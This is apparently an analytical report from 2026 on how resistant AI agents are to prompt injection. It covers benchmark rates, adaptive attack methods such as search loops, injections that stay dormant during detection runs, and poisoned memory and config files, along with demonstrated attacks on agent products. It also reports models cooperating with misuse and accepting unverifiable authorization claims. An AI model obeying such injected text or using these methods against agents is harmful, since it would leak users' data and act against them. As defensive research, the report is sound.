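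When Fable 5 fell back to an older model, attacks succeeded 1.13% of the time, compared with 0.06% when Fable 5.1 did. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity fallbacks for both, so the difference probably comes from which requests the classifiers diverted. They diverted 60% of Fable 5's runs but only 23% of Fable 5.1's, and those diverted from Fable 5.1 were mostly coding tasks, where these attacks seldom work on any recent Claude model. A different mix of tasks could also explain part of the twentyfold improvement in the runs each model handled itself, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

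### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, overstates how often persistent attackers succeeded in these tests. For Opus 4.5, *p* is 0.047, so it gives

1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%.

The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The other tests with enough published figures deviate in the same direction.

| Model and test | Rate at one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
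|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5, IPI | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 never worked in 37% of the scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%. The attacker would have succeeded in 34% of the scenarios after ten attempts and in 63% after 100. These figures almost exactly match what Gray Swan measured. Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, and other mixtures would fit the three figures too. But any spread in difficulty pulls the measured rate below the prediction, because further attempts add nothing in easy scenarios where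 one has already succeeded and keep failing in very hard ones.

A company may be safe against a persistent attacker if its agent resembles one of the scenarios that were hard to attack, but it faces a higher risk than the average if its agent resembles one that was easy to attack. Nobody can tell from the average which case applies to a given company, but an attacker can find out by trying.

With the newest models, the number of agents that meet an attack may matter more than the number of attempts on any one of them. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent exposures give a chance of

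1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

that at least one attack succeeds. An exposure here means an agent reading a text that contains an attack, not just reading any text. If one web page in 10,000 were malicious, agents would have to read about ten million pages to meet a thousand attacks. For a single user that is a long time, but for a product with millions of users it isn't.

Exposures are not fully independent either. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand copies of the same assistant, the copies will tend to fail or resist together. The chance that at least one is hijacked is then below 63%, but an attack that works will probably hijack several. The average number hijacked is the same as if the exposures were independent.

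### How other developers' models compare

Claude models outperformed all others on the IPI benchmark. In the September results, the strongest competitor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most other competitors fell between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1, at 1.0%, clearly fits Anthropic's description of all its models as substantially more robust than other frontier models, but Fable 5, at 6.5%, was not as far ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

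The test conditions differed between models. Gray Swan tested Claude models without any safeguards specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the other models were tested through their public interfaces, which may include such safeguards. Any effect of this difference would have favored Anthropic's competitors. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1. If they are also the hardest for Qwen, its overall score makes it look more resistant to attack than it is.

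Results on another benchmark, LivePI, also put a Claude model first. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists these attack success rates from May 2026:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 29.6% |

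Anthropic's lead is smaller here, and the runner-up comes from a Chinese developer. Google's model is last on this list, although another Google model was the best non-Claude model on IPI, so a developer's name is evidently a poor guide to how a particular model will do.

In OpenAI's own test, 2.87% of indirect injections worked against GPT-6 Sol. That figure can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 0.1% because the two companies used different attacks, and a success rate depends at least as much on the attacks as on the model. Only a test that runs the same attacks on both models could show which is more resistant.

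Even a shared benchmark can mislead if its attacks stay the same, as Google found with Gemini 2.5. Anthropic's lead on IPI was measured against attacks that people had already found.

### Different settings, different winners

An overall score also doesn't show where a model is weak. At 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 1.0% of the time overall, but 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The computer-use figure is the relevant one for a user who lets the model operate a desktop.

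Computer use may be harder to defend because the agent sees everything as a screenshot. It legitimately uses buttons, menus and dialog boxes to decide what to do next, and an attacker's text appears in the same image. This is only a guess, but it fits the view that models rely more on how text looks than on where it comes from.

Progress in this setting has still been large. Two more tests from the September card show which Claude model did best in each of two settings. In both, the models reasoned before acting (which Anthropic calls thinking) and had no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

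| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, successful attempts | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% | 2.50% |
| Computer use, scenarios broken (of 14) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Browser, successful attempts | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% | 6.04% |
| Browser, scenarios broken (of 110) | 10 | 7 | 2 | 18 |

Seven months earlier, 17.8% of attack attempts against Opus 4.6 on computer use had succeeded. If the 14 scenarios are the same, the number that attackers could break within 200 attempts fell from 11 to 2. The success rate per attempt fell a hundredfold, so there is little doubt that resistance improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the attacker may have changed.

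Size and general ability don't determine how well a model resists hijacking. Sonnet 5, which is smaller than the Opus and Fable models, was the hardest to hijack in the browser but over ten times easier to hijack than Opus 5 in computer use. It also resisted Shade's coding attacks best when it could think first.

Attacks in computer use succeeded much more often when the models ran without thinking. The success rate rose from 0.18% to 3.57% against Opus 5 and from 2.25% to 4.86% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan found an error in the results in earlier system cards. The Claude 5 runs labeled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking, because the default setting had changed. Comparing those older figures with the corrected ones would wrongly suggest that the models had become easier to hijack.

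Fallbacks had a stronger effect in the browser than on the IPI benchmark. Each model faced 1,100 attempts in the browser, and 29 succeeded against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20 of those 29, though it did so in only 11% of all attempts. Roughly one attack in six therefore worked when Opus 4.8 was answering, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 was. The attacks originally targeted Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.8, which may be why they worked so well on it. Fable 5.1 itself was probably more resistant than its 2.64% attack success rate suggests, but users get the model together with its fallback.

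When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attacks on browser agents had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem. That report concerned Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own software. In the September browser tests, which used a different set of 110 scenarios, attackers succeeded in seven with the added safeguards off and in none with them on. The reported zero is thus better evidence for the whole product than for the model, and it covers only the attacks in the test.

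Results for the Mythos line were similarly uneven earlier in the year. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but on coding and computer-use safety tests it scored between its two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

### The fall 2026 models

Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, three weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic is a little more cautious in the system card, where it writes that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported there.

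According to the same summary, Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. This seems to contradict the good injection results, unless it concerns a situation that the injection tests leave out, perhaps text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the model's treatment of pasted text among the behaviors that differ from Opus 5 and need special handling, though that may be a separate problem.

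Pasted text would be hard for any model to handle. If the user in the inbox example copies the stranger's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the hidden request arrives as part of the user's message, which the model has learned to trust more than tool output. A rule that ranks sources cannot help, because the text is correctly labeled as coming from the user. The model has to work out from the content which words are the user's own.

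Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, the cheap model of the same generation, in October. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it resists injection better than any earlier Haiku. It largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was again in graphical computer use.

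This matters because developers often give cheap models repetitive jobs, such as sorting mail or reading many web pages, that expose them to a lot of outside text. Haiku 5.5 can also work as a subagent, a helper that does part of a coding task for a larger model. If the helper reads a malicious file, the larger model's resistance offers only partial protection.

### Refusing malicious users

Resistance to injection protects users from strangers. Developers also want agents to refuse users who ask for something harmful, and on this the record since late 2025 shows no comparable improvement. Anthropic uses two tests. One is the Claude Code test on which Sonnet 5 proved more cautious than Sonnet 4.6. The other gives a computer-use agent 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. Anthropic's September results, without the additional safeguards that it uses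 in its products, were:

| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests completed | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.71% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests in coding and the most in computer use, so a model's tendency to refuse isn't consistent between two kinds of work. There is no clear trend over time either. HackerNoon gives the computer-use refusal rate as 88.39% for Opus 4.5 and 88.34% for Opus 4.6, both slightly higher than the 85.71% for Mythos 5.1, which is far more resistant to injection than either.

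Small differences between releases deserve little weight because the tests have also changed. HackerNoon reports 77.68% for Haiku 4.5 on malicious computer use, but Anthropic reported 58.9% for the same model in October. Sonnet 5 completed 91.55% of the permitted security requests according to its own system card and 96.9% according to the September system card. Anthropic attributes such shifts to updates in its evaluations.

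Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of the two kinds of safety diverging. It matched or improved on Opus 5 in every injection test, but of the models Anthropic evaluated with it, it refused malicious requests least often and completed permitted security tasks most often. On malicious computer use, it refused less often than Haiku 5.5, whose refusal rate was about 82.6%, so its rate was well below the 93.75% that Opus 5 had reached in September. A change in the test might account for some of that drop.

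Resistance to injections and refusal of malicious requests from users do not improve together because they require different judgments. A model can often resist an injection by noticing that a request does not come from the user or serve the user's task. A malicious user's request passes both checks, so the model has to judge what the user intends to do with the result. In security work, the same scan can help a website's owner or an attacker. A developer that wants its model to help security professionals will therefore make it accept more of these requests, and some malicious ones will get through.

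Mythos 5.1 has a related weakness. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, it cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorization it could not verify. A user can make such a claim to get forbidden help, but a stranger can also make one in an email. Mythos 5.1's excellent injection score suggests that it rarely falls for the claims in Gray Swan's collection, but the score doesn't show how it would do against more convincing ones.

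Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with more of the permitted requests. It also refused fewer harmless questions in ordinary chat, down from 3.05% to 0.82%. But Haiku 4.5 had started from a low level, and the gains mostly brought Haiku 5.5 close to where the larger models already were.

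## How attackers adapt to a defense

Anthropic's main injection benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and try again. A defense that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one designed to get around it.

### Trial, feedback and revision

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes several candidate attacks, scores them by how the target responds, selects the most promising, and uses them to decide what to try next. In the inbox example, the attacker could send a message to a test assistant, watch what it does, and keep revising the message until the assistant forwards something, without having to understand why the final version works.

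How quickly attackers adapt depends largely on the feedback they get. Someone with a copy of the model has what security researchers call white-box access, and can inspect its internal state and calculate how each change to the input affects the output. Someone who sees only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs can still tell which failed attempts came close. Outsiders attacking a commercial agent usually see only its final output or actions. Even if they learn only whether each attempt worked, they can rank attacks by trying each one several times and comparing how often they succeed.

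Attacks also differ in who or what revises them. Gradient methods calculate the next change from the target model's internals. They are unreliable against language models because text changes in whole tokens, and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Reinforcement learning trains one language model to attack another, as with OpenAI's GPT-Red. Search methods keep a pool of the best attacks so far and have a language model vary and combine them. Human attackers read the agent's answers and come up with a different attack.

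### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first learned how much adaptation matters from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Around 2013 they found that they could make such a program mislabel a picture by changing it in ways a person would barely notice. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *AutoDojo* that many of the defenses proposed afterward did well against fixed attacks but broke in 2018, once researchers adapted the attacks to each defense. Later developers ran adaptive attacks before publishing, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses that had been tested this way. Tramèr's team presumably tried harder to break these defenses than their developers had.

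Adding a detector didn't help much either. Nasr and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images, because an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

Developers did get lasting protection when they generated new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training, instead of training on a fixed set. Even then, the classifier resisted only the kinds of changes included in training. OpenAI follows the same principle by training attacker and defenders together, so its method has a better precedent than training on a stock of old injections. But the protection may likewise be limited to the kinds of attack GPT-Red can find.

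Automated attacks are less useful for testing language models than for testing image classifiers. Researchers had standard algorithms that found successful attacks on image classifiers with little compute and far more reliably than any person could, but nothing comparable exists for text. One well-known gradient method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each, to produce a string of only 20 tokens, and expert humans routinely do better by trial and error. If an automated attack fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak.

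Many researchers have tested LLM defenses by reusing old attacks or by running general-purpose algorithms with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that of defenses for image models a decade earlier.

### Twelve published defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop prompt injection. For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defense. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defenses fall into four families, and each family failed for a somewhat different reason.

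Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are prompting defenses. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Static attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful type of attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the malicious task appears to be part of fulfilling that request.

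Meta-SecAlign, a defense based on training, had a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, according to its developers. Nasr et al. reached 96% in the same setting, while He et al. measured only 12.5% with a small attacking model. The last two studies also used different tasks and perhaps different sizes of the defended model, but the gap shows that a success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

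**Filtering.** Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that flag suspicious text, and gave the search attack each detector's confidence score as feedback. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

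MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON flags it. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this method and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The rate rose because an attacker who knows about the second run can design the injection to stay inactive in it. Keeping the method secret would therefore have prevented only a fifth of the successful attacks.

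These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's original test where they could, so the tasks, models and definitions of success vary. They also placed no real limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, however much computing that took. In their view, a defense that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for a day is not secure. That is the right standard for an agent that can move large sums of money. For an agent that handles an ordinary inbox, a defense that takes a day of computing to break, instead of one email, would still keep many attackers away. Nasr and colleagues also recommend detectors as a limited safeguard against unsophisticated attacks.

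The study is also better evidence about defenses added to a model than about the newest models, because its agents ran on models such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out long before Fable 5.1.

### What people find

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. With only limited feedback from the system, they produced 265 working attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since it compares hundreds of people with different ideas to a single search method.

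Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not rely on automated attacks alone, "at least for now". Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red broke far more of its recreated contest scenarios than human red-teamers did. Humans may therefore no longer be better attackers than automated systems, at least for a developer that can spend as much on training an attacker as OpenAI did.

Participants in large contests have broken every model they attacked. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran with agents built on models from ten developers. Participants made more than two million attempts and caused about 60,000 policy violations, including at least one by every agent. Depending on the model, 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on another model. An attacker can therefore do much of the trial and error on one model and use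 the resulting attacks on another.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) set participants a harder task. A successful attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the same inbox and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user then receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. A log of tool calls would show the attack, but few people read such logs.

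The contest drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable to the higher ones from Nasr and colleagues. They are shares of all attempts, including every draft that a participant tried and discarded, whereas the 100% for human attackers is the share of cases that at least one of several hundred people broke.

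For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, without leveling off as it might have if participants had used up the model's weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a successful attack with a few words changed counted as a new success. The steady growth could therefore come from a few ideas that participants reworded many times. Even so, it shows that participants didn't run out of working variants during the contest, which matters to a developer who hopes to block attacks one at a time.

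Dziemian and colleagues found some general attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They have not published the attack texts that worked on closed commercial models, but they shared with each developer the data on its own models and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes.

Participants could see the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected text. That is reasonable given what the participants knew, but not given their skill. Most attempts came from people of very mixed experience, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A model that the average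 participant beat 0.5% of the time could do much worse against the most skilled ones.

### Adapting with only a yes or no

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test how well an attacker can do with much less help. The only feedback their automated attacker gets is whether an injection succeeded. It is not told what the user will ask or which defense the agent runs, if any, but it has general knowledge of the kinds of defense in published research.

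AutoDojo starts with known attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. In each round, a language model reviews the top five, suggests why they did well or badly and what sort of defense might be responsible, and writes one new injection. The system places this injection in a text, such as a hotel review, that the agent reads while handling several different requests, and counts how many of those requests it hijacks. After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best of the new injections. Each injection is tested on several requests because a real attacker plants one text and cannot tailor it to every reader. This also separates attacks that work reliably from those that succeeded once by chance.

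Six rounds were enough to find injections that got past filters much more often than AgentDojo's standard attack did. The table gives the attack success rates for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Filter | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

PIGuard completely blocked the standard attack on every model, but more than a quarter of the attacks got through after six rounds of revision. When Nasr and colleagues let their attacker see PIGuard's confidence score, 71% got through. The two studies used different setups, but it makes sense that an attacker with more feedback would do better.

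A low attack success rate can also be due to the model rather than the filter. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so the rate would have been close to zero with any filter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against PIGuard to only 4.6%. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents also finished between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed.

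Ma and colleagues also tested two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and a reminder of the user's request. Spotlighting was among the weaker defenses even against the standard attack, so AutoDojo had little protection to undo. Prompting defenses make it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction, but they don't limit what the agent can do once it accepts one. Defenses that use fixed rules to restrict the agent's actions generally held up better.

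How much the user left open made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups:

- requests that specify everything, such as changing an address to one given in full;
- requests that name the action but leave details to a document, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file;
- requests that leave even the action to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

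The standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time in the first group, 63.9% in the second and 87.5% in the third. Filters seemed to shrink this gap, but AutoDojo widened it again. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 54.2% of the time when the user left the action open. An injected item on a to-do list can look just like the other items, so a filter that searches for text resembling a command can miss it. Developers can't simply advise users against delegating in this way, because agents are supposed to be good at handling such requests.

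Adaptive attacks are not necessarily strong. AutoDojo is far from the strongest possible attacker, and against some weak defenses it did worse than the standard attack, partly because Ma and colleagues required its injections to differ from the ones it started with. Earlier automated methods could be even weaker. With the same number of trials on GPT-4o-mini, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks got past DataFilter only 5.7% of the time, less than half the rate of the old handwritten attack.

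### More tries or better tries

An adaptive attacker makes many attempts, so some of its successes may come from persistence rather than learning. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested a language model that attacked agents across 21 scenarios for up to 15 rounds and could change its approach after each response. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, so previous attempts could not alert it. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% counting only the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over all 15. Either learning or the additional attempts could explain the increase.

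Repetition alone could account for much of this increase, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Measuring how much the feedback added would require a comparison with an attacker that also makes 15 tries but ignores the responses. AutoDojo provides better evidence that skillful use of feedback matters, because every attacker in its comparison had the same number of trials. AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the best earlier method.

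Jain and colleagues used three leading language models as attackers. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. A developer who tests with only one automated attacker, however good, will probably miss attacks that another would find.

Models with similar overall scores also had different weak points. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, a difference too small to matter. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The rates in that scenario come from only about 15 runs each, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The models' ranking was only weakly consistent across scenarios, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order every time. Attackers can exploit this because they only need to find one task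 that a particular model handles badly.

### The same models against a better attacker

All of these comparisons vary several things at once. Anthropic's September 2026 system card provides the clearest measurement of what a better attacker can do. It reports two rounds of coding tests on the same models and the same 40 scenarios, with different versions of Shade.

Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. Gray Swan trained the older version on the 40 scenarios by having it attack earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 against each model. The table gives the attack success rates without Anthropic's probes, which lower most of them considerably.

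| Model | Older Shade, attempts | Older Shade, scenarios broken (of 40) | Newer Shade, attempts | Newer Shade, scenarios broken (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 3.61% | 29 | 84.94% | 40 |
| Fable 5, with thinking | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |
| Fable 5.1, with thinking | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.30% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |
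| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% | 4 | 40.30% | 40 |

The success rate against Opus 5 with thinking rose from 2.68% with the older Shade to 90.93% with the newer one. The older Shade had already succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, which was some warning against concluding from the 2.68% rate that Opus 5 resists nearly all coding attacks.

The models also ranked differently. Opus 5 did clearly better than both Fable models against the older attacker, but worst of all the models against the newer one. Letting Sonnet 5 think first made no clear difference in the older test, where only a few dozen attacks worked in total, but it halved the attack success rate in the newer one.

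#### What the fallback changes

Some results in the table come from Opus 4.8 rather than the model named, because the cybersecurity classifier handed it many coding requests, as it did on the IPI benchmark. In the older test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. The two Fable models have nearly the same rate on that test because both figures mostly measure Opus 4.8.

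Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded on the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 in the older test and 2,826 in the newer one. Every successful attack in Fable 5.1's newer result was against Opus 4.8, which had taken over about 64% of the requests. Dividing the overall success rate of 56.87% by 64% gives a rate of roughly 89% against Opus 4.8.

The newer Shade may be able to hijack Fable 5.1 despite these results. The classifier diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and in a coding test those may well include the most effective attacks. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these results how Fable 5.1 would have handled those requests. In any case, the combination that customers use failed more than half the time.

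The fallback complicates the result for Opus 5 too. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the older test, and Anthropic doesn't give the share for the newer one. But a change in that share could not have produced the jump. The older Shade succeeded in only 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered for Fable 5.1, so even if Opus 4.8 had answered everything sent to Opus 5, the older Shade would probably have succeeded only about 10% of the time, far below 91%. Anthropic also confirms that the newer Shade hijacked Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly, not just their fallback.

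Sonnet 5 gives the simplest comparison because none of its requests fell back to a weaker model in the older test. Its attack success rate with thinking rose about 65-fold, from 0.30% to 19.47%. The same model can therefore resist almost every attempt by one attacker and fail about one time in five against another.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic regards the newer test as a useful stress test but not as a forecast of real attacks. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, and it gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. Anthropic still plans to use the newer Shade as its main coding benchmark, which suggests it expects to learn more from the high numbers than from the old low ones.

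The 200 attempts matter less for this attacker than they did for the older Shade. With a success rate of 91%, this attacker would usually succeed on the first try. The older Shade failed on nearly every attempt, but with 200 tries it still broke most of the scenarios.

The stronger objection is that the attacker trained on the test scenarios. An attacker who has practiced on the same files, tools and user requests knows far more than a stranger who plants a malicious comment in some public code. But attackers can rehearse on their own copy of a commercial agent, and many programmers work on open-source projects whose files are public. Such an attacker would still have to guess what the user will ask for. AutoDojo's attacker had to do this too, and it raised success rates substantially but got past each of the three filters in the table above no more than about a third of the time.

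Testing the newer Shade on scenarios it had never practiced on would show how much of the 91% depends on practice. The test would be most useful if it included Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which came out after these results.

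## Attacks on agents in everyday use

Researchers have broken into many agent products outside laboratories, and web scans have found thousands of injections, but confirmed cases of an injection harming a user are much harder to find. News reports often don't distinguish between these kinds of evidence. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work on a product. An attempt detected in the wild shows that someone planted an attack, but not whether any agent obeyed it. A confirmed case of harm requires a real attacker and a real victim.

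### Demonstrations against products

Researchers demonstrated attacks on AI agents in quick succession in the summer of 2026. In June, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to leak login credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). In early July, *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) described tests in which four of seven AI browsers could be tricked into handing over personal data. Later that month, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents in a victim's ChatGPT workspace. Four research teams broke agents in four different ways within about ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

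One of the four attacks was on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. Manifold Security found that another extension with access to Anthropic's website could forge a click that starts one of Claude's nine built-in tasks. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw by examining the code. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default the user has to approve the task, but anyone who has switched approval off gets no warning. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 with approval on and 9.6 with it off.

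Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the prompt that loads is Anthropic's own. The attack worked whether the extension ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Adversarial training could not have prevented it, because the attacker writes nothing for the model to resist. A fixed rule that Anthropic introduced in May did limit the damage by restricting outsiders to the nine tasks. An earlier flaw had let them give Claude any instruction.

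Manifold reported the forged click on May 21. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, but the vulnerable code was unchanged in the July 7 version, and no fix had appeared by July 14.

This attack works only on someone who has already installed a malicious extension, and most demonstrations depend on a condition of this kind. The number of demonstrations is also weak evidence about whether agents are becoming less safe, since researchers publish the attacks that work and more researchers are now looking for them. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* had already listed demonstrations against about ten agent products in August 2025. All of these demonstrations began by exposing a model to untrusted content.

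### Other routes to the agent

An injection in an email reaches the agent as tool output, and developers train models to resist instructions in tool output. A model may be more likely to follow the same text if it arrives by another route.

One way to attack an agent is through the description that comes with each tool, which the tool's supplier writes and the agent reads to learn what the tool does. In January 2026, Check Point warned that attackers had begun to exploit the tools that connect models to documents and other systems, according to *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (Salivio, 2026).

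Attackers can also use configuration files, which coding agents load at the start of a session and treat as standing instructions. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a planted configuration file as the durable way around a commercial model's safeguards, because the agent continues to trust it across sessions. That finding appears to concern criminals who jailbreak agents they run themselves. But programmers also download projects written by strangers, and The Hacker News mentions a flaw in Claude Code that let a hostile project steal a developer's access keys.

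Many assistants also store facts and preferences about the user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) explains that if an attacker gets an instruction into this memory, the assistant treats it as a legitimate preference of the user. Faizan points out in *Beyond Prompt Injection* that an ordinary injection usually ends with the session, whereas a stored one can affect an unrelated task much later. It would also be harder to trace, because the page that planted it may no longer be in the conversation. Faizan describes a threat rather than an incident, though one of the four July demonstrations used poisoned memory.

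Attackers can also hijack an agent without giving it instructions. In July, researchers from Seoul National University, Largosoft and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign demonstrated "agent data injection", which targets the data an agent relies on. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the weaknesses. According to Forkast, ChatGPT Atlas was immune because it gives the elements of a web page random identifiers instead of predictable ones. Training a model to ignore commands in outside text probably helps little against this attack. Atlas was protected by a software design choice, but LayerX had broken the same browser a month earlier by different means.

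### Injections on the web and in traffic

Four groups have measured attempted attacks. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and so did the academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Check Point used data from their own monitoring.

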